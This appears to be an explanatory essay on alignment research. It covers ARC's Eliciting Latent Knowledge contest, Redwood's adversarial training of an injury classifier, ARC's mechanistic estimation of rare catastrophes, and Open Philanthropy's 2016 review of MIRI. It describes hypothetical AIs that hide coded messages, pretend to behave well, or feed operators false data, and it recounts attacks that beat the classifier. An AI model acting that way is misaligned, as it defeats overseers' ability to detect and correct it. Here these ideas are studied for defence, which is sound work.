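In January and February 2022, ARC invited the public to propose solutions. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to get past the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it did not have to solve the problem. ARC answered each main family of proposals with a counterexample.

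Sam Marks's entry used a thief who raises a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera. The screen goes up twice as fast on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames. The diamond's fate is the same in the ninth and tenth attempts, so the translator's answer barely changes, while the simulator's flips from stolen to safe. Marks proposed penalising such jumps. This requires knowing when two situations are nearly the same, which would be difficult if the predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, as it might, because adding "not" is a tiny change with a large effect.

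The most common prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter when its answers help a second AI, since true answers should carry useful information. ARC replied that a reporter could pass coded information to the second AI through its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon.

Other entrants suggested training a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors, so that the reporter would only have to stay honest through small changes. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system made honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample was a predictor that develops a second, very different way of making predictions. Adding a human simulator for the new part might then be easier than learning to translate it.

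ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries, but most of them explored approaches it had already considered. That suggests ARC had covered the obvious ideas well, but a two-month contest can't show much about whether a solution exists. EleutherAI, a research group that studies language models, later studied the problem in existing networks, and ARC moved on to the approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

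### Are the stories too strange, or the problem too vague?

No real network will reason purely by simulating atoms. *Eliciting latent knowledge* mostly assumes that the predictor uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked facts in which the probability of each depends on some of the others. Real networks are much messier than that too. Christiano agreed, but he expected capable networks to do something like this simple reasoning some of the time, along with much else. He also knew of no alignment method that works because a network is messy. If a method fails on simple reasoning, he saw no reason to expect it to succeed on complicated reasoning that includes the simple kind.

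This is a fair defence of using strange stories to reject a claim that a method always works, but it doesn't show that the rejected methods would fail on the networks people actually build. ARC conceded this about one family of contest entries, which would compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The counterexample might not be computationally feasible, and ARC expected that in practice the compressor would translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. That might still be useful to a developer with no better method.

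The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. A computer scientist studying an algorithm's worst case can write down the exact input that produces it, but nobody can fully specify a story about the world. In *My research methodology*, Christiano compared his work to early cryptography, where researchers began with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. *Eliciting latent knowledge* does limit counterexamples to cases where the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information to know better.

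In the discussion of Christiano's post, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decided that a story was convincing enough to abandon a method. Shah recalled that, years earlier, people had questioned how amplification could let helpers who know only one language oversee an AI that translates between two, which seemed to him much the same problem as the off-screen information. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until something shows otherwise. But he had discussed the translation example in about 2016, still thought in mid-2017 that amplification might work without too many big changes, and decided only by early 2018 that it needed something fundamentally new. He explained that what safety required had been less clear to him then. So the method depends a good deal on its user's judgment, which can take years to settle.

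Wei Dai asked why the comparison with cryptography didn't make Christiano more pessimistic, given how often systems with security proofs turn out to have holes. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks on these systems in advance, but that the people building the systems don't care enough to stop them. He also thought the two problems might differ, because a cryptographer faces an adversary who already exists, while alignment is more about not creating one.

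### The odds, and why experiments could not wait

Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a method that seems to work, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. In *AMA* he put the chance of an algorithm that should work on paper at about 50-50, and called this perhaps his biggest disagreement with the people around him. He summed up their view as "sure doesn't sound like that's going to happen", though they were excited for him to try.

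He admitted that his optimism came from a "soup" of intuitions. He had long believed that theoretical problems can usually be settled one way or the other, and he thought egregious misalignment was so unlike what developers want that it should be avoidable. He compared this to writing a program that unzips files. A malicious file might make careless code record every keystroke and send it to a stranger, but a programmer should be able to prevent this without knowing every fact about compression. One critic objected that programmers know how to write the safe version of such code, whereas nobody can yet write down the equivalent for AI.

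He told Filan that by the end of 2022 he would pretty much know if the work was going nowhere, and in 2026 he was still looking for new methods.

Christiano also saw roughly a 50 percent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming, in which case only experiments would matter. He therefore wanted theory and experiments to proceed in parallel. Experiments might reveal dangers or helpful facts that nobody had thought of, and the field needed teams practiced at making techniques work. Even a good theoretical method would leave questions for experiments, such as whether an aligned system costs 1.01 times as much as an unaligned one or 101 times. He expected the applied work to end up larger than the theory by orders of magnitude.

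### Redwood's attempt at near-perfect reliability

Christiano proposed one such experiment to Redwood Research. It aimed to build a system that never makes one particular kind of mistake, even when people try to cause it. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately simple task. A language model reads three sentences of a story and must add a fourth in which no one gets injured. A smaller model, the classifier, scores each proposed sentence for injury and blocks those that score too high.

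They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, mostly drawn from fan fiction. Then they attacked it in three rounds and retrained it on the successful attacks and near variants. Contractors wrote 1,492 training examples by hand, GPT-3 paraphrases added 12,514 more, and contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
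|---|---|---|
| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 in a random test set | 2 | 2 |
| Average time to find a successful attack with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

On a random test set of 100,033 snippets, the classifier was already very reliable before anyone attacked it. Much of this reliability came from a very strict cut-off, which blocked any sentence scoring above about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 and so rejected more than half of the proposed sentences. Raters still liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort an attacker needed, but an attacker with the tool could still succeed in under half an hour.

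A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* conceded that the project had fallen "well short" of its target and that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the classifier to pass a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. Redwood suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more reliable elsewhere.

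Redwood didn't consider this a clean negative result either, because it had made avoidable mistakes. It had updated the model too rarely, and it had asked contractors for the lowest possible score, which led them to write borderline injuries when it most needed blatant ones. The task was also a poor stand-in for misalignment. A small classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, however well it has learned what people want. The disasters Redwood worried about most, such as an AI that hacks its own data centre and feeds false data to the operators, require skill, and a capable system could avoid them by not attempting them.

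The experiment also ran into a problem of measurement. The best and worst classifiers differed by a single miss in 100,033 snippets, too little to tell them apart. If a system fails with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tries is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If each random try fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tries falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a million tries, testers would therefore need about three million random tries without a failure, and in this case people had to label every one. In its later work on mechanistic estimates, ARC looks for a way to estimate such a failure rate without sampling.

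## Explaining neural networks without sampling them

ARC's attempt to estimate failure rates without sampling began in 2022 as a theory of how mathematicians make educated guesses, and by 2026 it had become a specific technical bet.

### Independence until there is a reason to drop it

Mathematicians can often estimate a quantity long before they can prove anything about it. One example is the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, that differ by two. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n being prime were independent of n + 2 being prime, both would be prime for about one n in (ln x)² near x. Adding up these probabilities for the numbers below a million gives an estimate of roughly 6,250 pairs.

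The true count is 8,169. The estimate is too low because the two events are related. A prime above 2 is odd, so the number two after it is also odd, which rules out the most common reason for not being prime. Correcting for this, and for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on, raises the estimate to about 8,250.

ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there could be a general system for such arguments. The basic rule is to presume that quantities are independent, then correct the estimate if someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

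ARC also believes that the right correction always exists. If a computation does something that a simple heuristic argument would not predict, there should be a structural reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no-coincidence principle". A trained network is a computation, so on this view its surprising behaviour has an explanation. But the explanation might be as large and unreadable as the network, so ARC wants a program to use it without a person having to understand it.

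### The matching sampling principle

For its first few years, this work had no benchmark for when an estimate was good enough. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried estimating the chance of rare outputs from language models. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods using a network's internals beat naive sampling at this task. The team then moved to simpler networks and a more general target, which ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that a mechanistic estimate, deduced from how a network works, can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation.

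If a sampler runs a network on N random inputs and averages the results, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the outputs. To match it, a mechanistic estimate needs:

expected squared error ≤ V/N, in roughly the time of N runs

The estimating program gets the network's weights and an explanation of about the same length. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions. In the most useful version, a second program builds the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself. ARC considers doubling the total compute a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

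"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles what has already been observed. Suppose a network takes inputs of n bits, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. Someone then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, which is close to zero for large n, because nobody has yet found a reason for the pattern to continue. Such an estimate would be perverse in most situations, but it makes more sense for an AI that might behave well in every test and badly afterwards. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and finding it would change the estimate.

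ARC argues that this caution need not make estimates worse than sampling. Its example is a circuit with 100 input bits that, by a simple argument, should output 1 half the time but actually does so 49 percent of the time. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. A gap that large can't be luck, so it must have a cause. Perhaps several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can describe the overlap. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. Then the explanation only has to identify the ten bits, and the program can check all 1,024 cases, which takes less computation than 10,000 runs.

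### Three rare conditions and a billion signs

The potential gain is largest for rare events. ARC imagines a catastrophe detector, a program that examines an AI's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, that each holds for one input in a million, and that they are independent. Then:

P(catastrophe) = 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

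Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe on average. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about a million runs each, or three million in all. Each condition would then occur only about once, so the estimates would be rough. Observing each condition 100 times would reduce the error to about 10 percent per condition and still take only 300 million runs.

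The estimate is accurate only if the three conditions are independent. If the same unusual inputs trigger all three, the true probability could be close to one in a million, and the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An AI trying to cause a catastrophe might well bring the conditions about together. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC physicist Michael Winer describes the aim as breaking a network into pieces that can't conspire. He explains that studying one neuron at a time would not be enough, because deception depends on how the parts interact.

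Winer's own example comes from number theory. Each whole number gets the sign +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. So 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. The task is to estimate the average sign of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion).

A sampler who factors 1,000 of them at random can expect an error of about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The heuristic approach presumes that both signs are equally common and that one number's sign is no guide to another's. The estimate is then zero, and the expected error is:

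1/√(2³⁰) = 1/32,768 ≈ 0.00003

This is about a thousand times more accurate and requires no factoring. If someone does factor 1,000 numbers, the mechanistic estimate is the sum of their signs divided by 2³⁰. The sampler divides the same sum by 1,000, which amounts to assuming that the other billion numbers have the same average sign as the sample.

Winer acknowledged that the estimate could be terrible if the signs were related after all, and in June 2026 nobody had proved that they cancel this well. The Riemann hypothesis, which AI helped to prove that November, guarantees nearly as much cancellation as independent coin flips would give. For any δ above zero, the total of the first N signs grows no faster than N^(1/2 + δ), while N coin flips would typically total about N^(1/2). The estimate requires only that the signs cancel, not that they are independent in every respect, which the hypothesis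 doesn't establish.

### Wide random networks

*My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting researcher's account, describes ARC's reputation for unusually theoretical and abstract work. The new target gave it problems that anyone could check on a computer. ARC began with geometric and combinatorial puzzles, such as finding the chance that a random direction satisfies many random constraints, and then turned to neural networks.

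Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied how to estimate the average output of a particular multilayer perceptron, a plain network in which every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. The network has random, untrained weights, and each number in its input is drawn at random from a standard bell curve.

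The first layer is easy. Take a neuron with two inputs and weights 3 and 4. The weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The neuron then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The average result is:

5/√(2π) ≈ 1.99

After that the values no longer follow an exact bell curve, and neurons that share inputs are correlated. Wu and colleagues therefore keep a list of cumulants, numbers that summarise the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The method goes through the network one layer at a time:

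1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights. This step introduces no new error, because the cumulants of a weighted sum follow directly from those of its parts.
3. Apply ReLU. This step is approximate, and the method ignores cumulants above some order K.
4. Repeat to the last layer and read off the mean.

In a wide network each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the sums stay close to a bell curve and the low-order cumulants hold most of the information. For a network of width n, the squared error shrinks like 1/nᴷ. A naive version fails because cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once don't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues treated these cumulants separately. When they removed that adjustment and a related one as a test, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

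For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error ε, they proved that their fastest version takes time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU.

The experiments compared error at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true answer. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they began to lose to sampling when K reached 4, although the theory implies that they would win again on a wider network. In the current code, most of the running time goes to steps that account for few of the arithmetic operations.

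The result for rare events is the most relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues estimated how often a network's final value exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. That many samples, 5,695, will usually contain no example of an event that happens once in 570,000 tries. For events that rare, the mechanistic estimate had a relative error below 30 percent, and it continued to outperform every alternative they tested until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer.

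They also used the estimates to train one small network to copy another without running any samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees cover only random networks, and a partly trained network is no longer random.

Hilton's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares ARC's plan to a proof by induction. Networks at the start of training are part of the base case. Hilton expects the inductive step, keeping the estimates accurate as training changes the network, to be much harder. Even the base case is incomplete, since nobody knows whether a mechanistic estimate can match sampling for very deep or very narrow random networks. In June, Hilton, Christiano and Wu invited the public to improve on ARC's algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes to come (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, 2026).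 The first round uses networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method had begun to struggle.

### From an estimate to an aligned AI

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use such estimates. While a network trains, a program would add each piece of structure to the explanation as the network acquires it. The estimator would use the explanation and a description of the inputs the AI will face to estimate the probability of catastrophe. Developers would train the AI to reduce that probability. Redwood's contractors had to find failures before anyone could train against them, but this process could work even if nobody had ever seen the AI do anything catastrophic.

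ARC's published results mostly concern the estimator. Winer is frank about how little exists of the rest.

**Structure in trained networks.** Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of this problem, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". His best guess is that explanations should resemble compressed descriptions. The game-playing network AlphaZero had no training data, so a short program with the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed can in principle reproduce it exactly. Running that program takes as long as the original training, so a useful explanation might add longer programs that run faster. Cryptographers think a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from running it, so ARC wants to collect the structure during training.

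Even tiny trained networks are hard to explain. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put a lot of work into understanding another with 432 parameters but did not succeed. After returning to ARC in 2026, Christiano wrote that it could not yet explain even the simplest networks by its own standard, and that doing so would be a huge milestone.

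Nobody can deduce facts about real data, such as how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so someone has to measure them. Winer thinks sampling the data is acceptable because training may have shaped a network to fool people, while nothing has shaped the outside world that way. For example, if inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown mean, ARC can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate what the network does on the whole curve. Real inputs are far more complicated, and ARC had spent very little time on them.

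The process needs an alignment target, a mathematical function that scores outcomes. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the plan. The function has to distinguish an AI that improves the world from one that persuades its user that the world has improved.

**Anomaly detection.** ARC once hoped to solve the puzzle of the diamond in the vault by checking whether an outcome looks good for the usual reason. If the footage normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there, a program that recognized this reason could flag footage that showed one because the camera had been tampered with. Winer lists anomaly detection as optional. He could not say how it would work, didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, and reported that ARC had mostly put the work on hold.

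### Which facts need explaining

David Matolcsi worked on this programme from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of it. His biggest worry in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and researchers explaining the network have to accept that as a brute fact. But if they also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, they will miss an AI that is only pretending.

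A program designed to explain as much as possible has the opposite problem. A model might encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting them. The program could then waste its time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model never used, and run out before reaching the deception. In 2025 ARC hoped that a suitable scoring rule would direct the program's effort to the right places, but Matolcsi saw no sign of one.

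Christiano answered in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC had been prepared to leave some facts about computation unexplained, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. Now it intends to explain everything in a purely computational system. It should be able to predict, more accurately than by playing out many games, how much losing a queen hurts a chess program's chances against a given opponent. Only facts about outside data may go unexplained, and ARC prefers the simplest ones that will do. For example, "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. Christiano also thought ARC no longer needed to limit how much it explained, because the estimator can use its own computing time on unstructured details.

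This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, mainly because it is easier to prove wrong. If ARC can't explain a chess network, it can't attribute the failure to messy data. But the answer makes the plan more ambitious, as Christiano acknowledged, and moves much of the difficulty to the earlier steps. It also leaves the problem of real data for later. Hilton had already conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic use in alignment can avoid that problem, since any AI worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

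A commenter on *Returning to ARC* had a more basic doubt: whether an AI serves someone's intentions depends on what the person wants and on the circumstances, so analyzing the network alone couldn't settle it. Replying to a related question, Christiano said ARC is starting with phenomena that have exact definitions, and will later have to refer to things like the diamond through the patterns they cause in what people observe. He said his ideas about that were "far from a complete story".

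### Two bets and their odds

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends mainly on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he gives that less than even odds. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, and he hopes it can find their explanations too. The history of mathematics is reasonable evidence for the first bet but weaker evidence for the second, since it mostly concerns patterns simple enough for a person to notice.

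Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He presents this work as a backup in case existing alignment methods break down. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that it will find out within 6 to 12 months.

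That deadline falls in the first half of 2027. In late September 2026, Winer's June post was still the newest on the Alignment Research Center's blog. In November Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board while remaining head of ARC, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. On that timetable, the AI that ARC is preparing for could arrive while ARC is still testing its bets.

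Leading AI companies have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to focus on solving practical problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to catch misbehaviour. Christiano said he understood why people were choosing more pragmatic work, since both ARC's approach and the older kind of ambitious interpretability are extremely hard.

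### AI doing the mathematics

By the summer of 2026, ARC's researchers were using AI extensively in their technical work. Christiano was hiring someone to lead the effort to automate ARC's research as quickly as possible. This person would build better tools and secure access to models and computing power.

Much of the work is well suited to automation. Winer describes the search for new estimators as "extremely parallelizable", because different people can take on different kinds of network or mathematical problem. There is also an obvious test for each proposed algorithm, which is whether it beats sampling when given the same compute. An AI could try many candidates and discard the ones that fail. There is no such test for whether a definition of structure is the right one, or for what an AI should be aligned to.

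Christiano expects AI to remain weaker at that kind of conceptual research for some time, and to produce "slop" that looks good in the short term. If existing methods fail, he thinks the people responding will be short of time and attention and will struggle to start ambitious projects that nobody has worked out in advance. So he wants ARC to do as much of the conceptual work as it can beforehand.

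## Would the theory apply to the AI that gets built?

In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, it made an unusual effort to find out whether agent foundations would help with the kind of AI people were likely to build. It published its conclusions and many of the reviews it had relied on, and MIRI published a reply.

### The 2016 review

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all in HRAD. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about reflection, the problem of how a system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would likely produce.

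Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the first four papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also served as outside reviewers. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and at the end the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

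The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. Some thought that solutions would be useful but hard to reach. The advisers agreed most strongly that this work was especially unlikely to help if AI based on deep learning transformed the world within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its judgment of the work's relevance particularly tentative.

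The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though the paper on reflection was the main exception. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

Open Philanthropy had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 instead, about a quarter of what MIRI expected to spend in 2016. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million was defensible.

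Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the five papers. It doubted its own assessment, since MIRI had worked on the problem for years when few others did. It expected MIRI to bring more technical people into the field and to preserve an unusual way of thinking there. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem, and to thank its senior staff for their time on the review. But it worried that MIRI's manner had put some mainstream researchers off the subject, and that apart from Jessica Taylor its staff had very little hands-on experience of machine learning.

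### The advisers' own agenda

A few months earlier, the four advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt, had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which argues that it is usually most productive to treat accident risk as a set of practical problems with modern machine learning. So Open Philanthropy had asked proponents of one research agenda to judge another. A commenter later pointed out that all four either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and worried that they might share a blind spot.

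The reviews by the eight outside academics only partly answer that worry. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which the grant's lead investigator explained what each group was asked to judge. The academics were to assess the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning. Only the advisers were to say whether such results would reduce the risks of AI. The academics therefore gave independent support to the verdict on progress, but the judgement of relevance came almost entirely from the four advisers and Open Philanthropy's staff.

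Still, a researcher with a rival agenda is not necessarily hostile. Christiano had worked with MIRI and had thought about these questions for longer than the other three advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic of the four about its research. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. Neutral judges would also have been hard to find, because few people outside MIRI knew its work well and most of those who did had already taken a view. The advisers' arguments are available, and their preference for machine learning is a reason to read them closely.

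### Why they doubted it would apply

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes an adviser's objection to the paper on reflection. The adviser expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb, using logic where it helped, and doubted that such a system would run into a problem about proving theorems. The adviser thought the work would matter if AI turned out very different from what researchers were on course to build, but that in that case there would probably be more time to do it.

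Another adviser took the case for the paper more seriously and rated it about as promising as other proposed safety research. But this adviser, too, thought people would probably have to train systems to reason well, and that the reliability of those systems would be "ultimately an empirical question".

The paper on "inductive coherence", a standard for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, drew a different complaint. The standard, like logical induction, guarantees only what a reasoner will do eventually, so a reasoner could meet it and still be dangerous when computing time is limited. Conversely, a reasoner that never notices some pattern could be quite safe as long as it knows how unsure it is.

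The adviser preferred research on flaws in real learning algorithms. For example, Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning method, systematically overestimates how much reward its actions will bring. Researchers had found a corrected version, double Q-learning, which improved performance when they applied it to modern neural networks.

Soares agreed with part of this. He wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based", and that MIRI used logic because it was the best available tool for describing claims about what a program will do. But he did not accept that relying on rules of thumb solves the problem, because if a rule of thumb approximates an ideal method that would not work, the approximation probably won't work well either. He considered double Q-learning good research that the machine-learning community would do without MIRI's help.

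He traced most of the disagreement to two other questions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning a smarter-than-human AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more optimistic than they were that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. He had in mind a change as large as the one from expert systems, which follow handwritten rules, to deep learning.

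The advisers asked whether the theory would apply to the AI they expected, but MIRI partly hoped the theory would lead people to build a different kind of AI. That autumn, in *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares (2016) described most of MIRI's work as introducing ideas to the field so that the developers of the first general AI would choose among designs that people could understand.

### Building an agent or predicting one

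Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found four different claims about how HRAD would help, which its supporters and critics had often mixed up:

| Claim | What HRAD would provide |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some useful knowledge, with no claim that it matters more than other research |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts for thinking about minds and agents, even without an exact theory |
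| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build an aligned AI from the ground up |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough to say roughly what any AI will do, however people built it |

The last two differ in their logic. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict the AI system x well enough to be satisfied with it. Then:

precise specification: there is some x for which P(x) is true
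prediction: P(x) is true for every x

Researchers who aim to build a system need only one good design, but they also need developers to use it. Prediction doesn't require developers to adopt a particular design, because it would cover a network trained by gradient descent as well as any other system, but it requires a far stronger theory. Soares's hope of steering the field is closest to precise specification. An adviser who asked how the work would help with a deep-learning system wanted something more like prediction.

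### Did the reviewers miss the point?

Before the reviews came in, Soares had written down how he thought they would go. These are his probabilities for the outside reviewers:

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 10% | 65% | 25% | The outside reviewer called it an important milestone |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
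| Learning with unbounded delays | 8% | 57% | 35% | One found gaps in the proofs and the other thought it added very little |
| Optimal predictors | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |

He was mostly right that the reviewers would not be impressed, though the paper on reflection did much better than he expected. That paper's outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The paper on delays did badly. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in "a day or two". Taylor later posted clarifications of the proofs that the other reviewer had questioned.

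Soares agreed that neither the paper on delays nor the one on inductive coherence was compelling on its own. He said the interesting part was how they related to each other. Inductive coherence respects logical relations, so if two claims cannot both be true, their probabilities never add up to more than 1. The method in the paper on delays learns from patterns, such as how often each digit of pi turns up. The simplest ways of getting these two abilities seemed incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. One adviser noticed the conflict and thought it might be more interesting than the paper itself, but was still not very optimistic.

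A donor to MIRI who knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair for a similar reason. MIRI had to work out how to state its problems before it could solve them, and the solution to a well-stated problem may look easy.

But MIRI had also told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that is true, their reaction is weak evidence about MIRI's progress, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell good work from bad. Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, thought poor research explained the reaction better than a failure to understand the work, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before. Soares took some of the blame, saying he had tried to answer Dewey's questions about which failure each topic would prevent when he should have explained at once that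 MIRI did not choose its topics that way.

### Dewey's odds

In 2017 Dewey published his own reasoning about HRAD. He had already received many objections from colleagues, advisers and MIRI, and he thought it very likely that some of what he wrote was mistaken.

He agreed with MIRI that the existing ideals of reasoning, including AIXI, were unsatisfying, but he doubted that a better one would be useful. He could find no case of anyone using a complete axiomatic description, the kind HRAD aimed at, to predict, explain, fix or prevent a problem in an actual AI system. AIXI came closest to what MIRI wanted, and two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness.

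He also thought a correct description could be unhelpful. For example, one might in theory describe a network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal learner, but that might explain nothing about how the network works or when it will fail. A practical approximation might also lose most of the ideal's good properties.

His estimates went down in stages:

- He gave roughly a 25 percent chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at all.
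- He gave about 20 percent to mature HRAD significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. This took into account how few AI researchers supported the work.
- He gave about 10 percent once he allowed for other research, and thought this was the figure that should guide decisions.

The last step implies that in about half the cases where HRAD would otherwise have helped, he expected other research to make it unnecessary.

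He was least sure how to interpret the lack of support. AI researchers had taken an interest in other topics from MIRI, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, so he did not think MIRI's isolation from academia fully explained it. But he was fairly confident that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, and few professional philosophers had taken that up either.

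### The better bet

Dewey preferred an alternative, "learning to reason from humans", which drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Developers would train an AI to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It would also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations or when an action could do serious damage.

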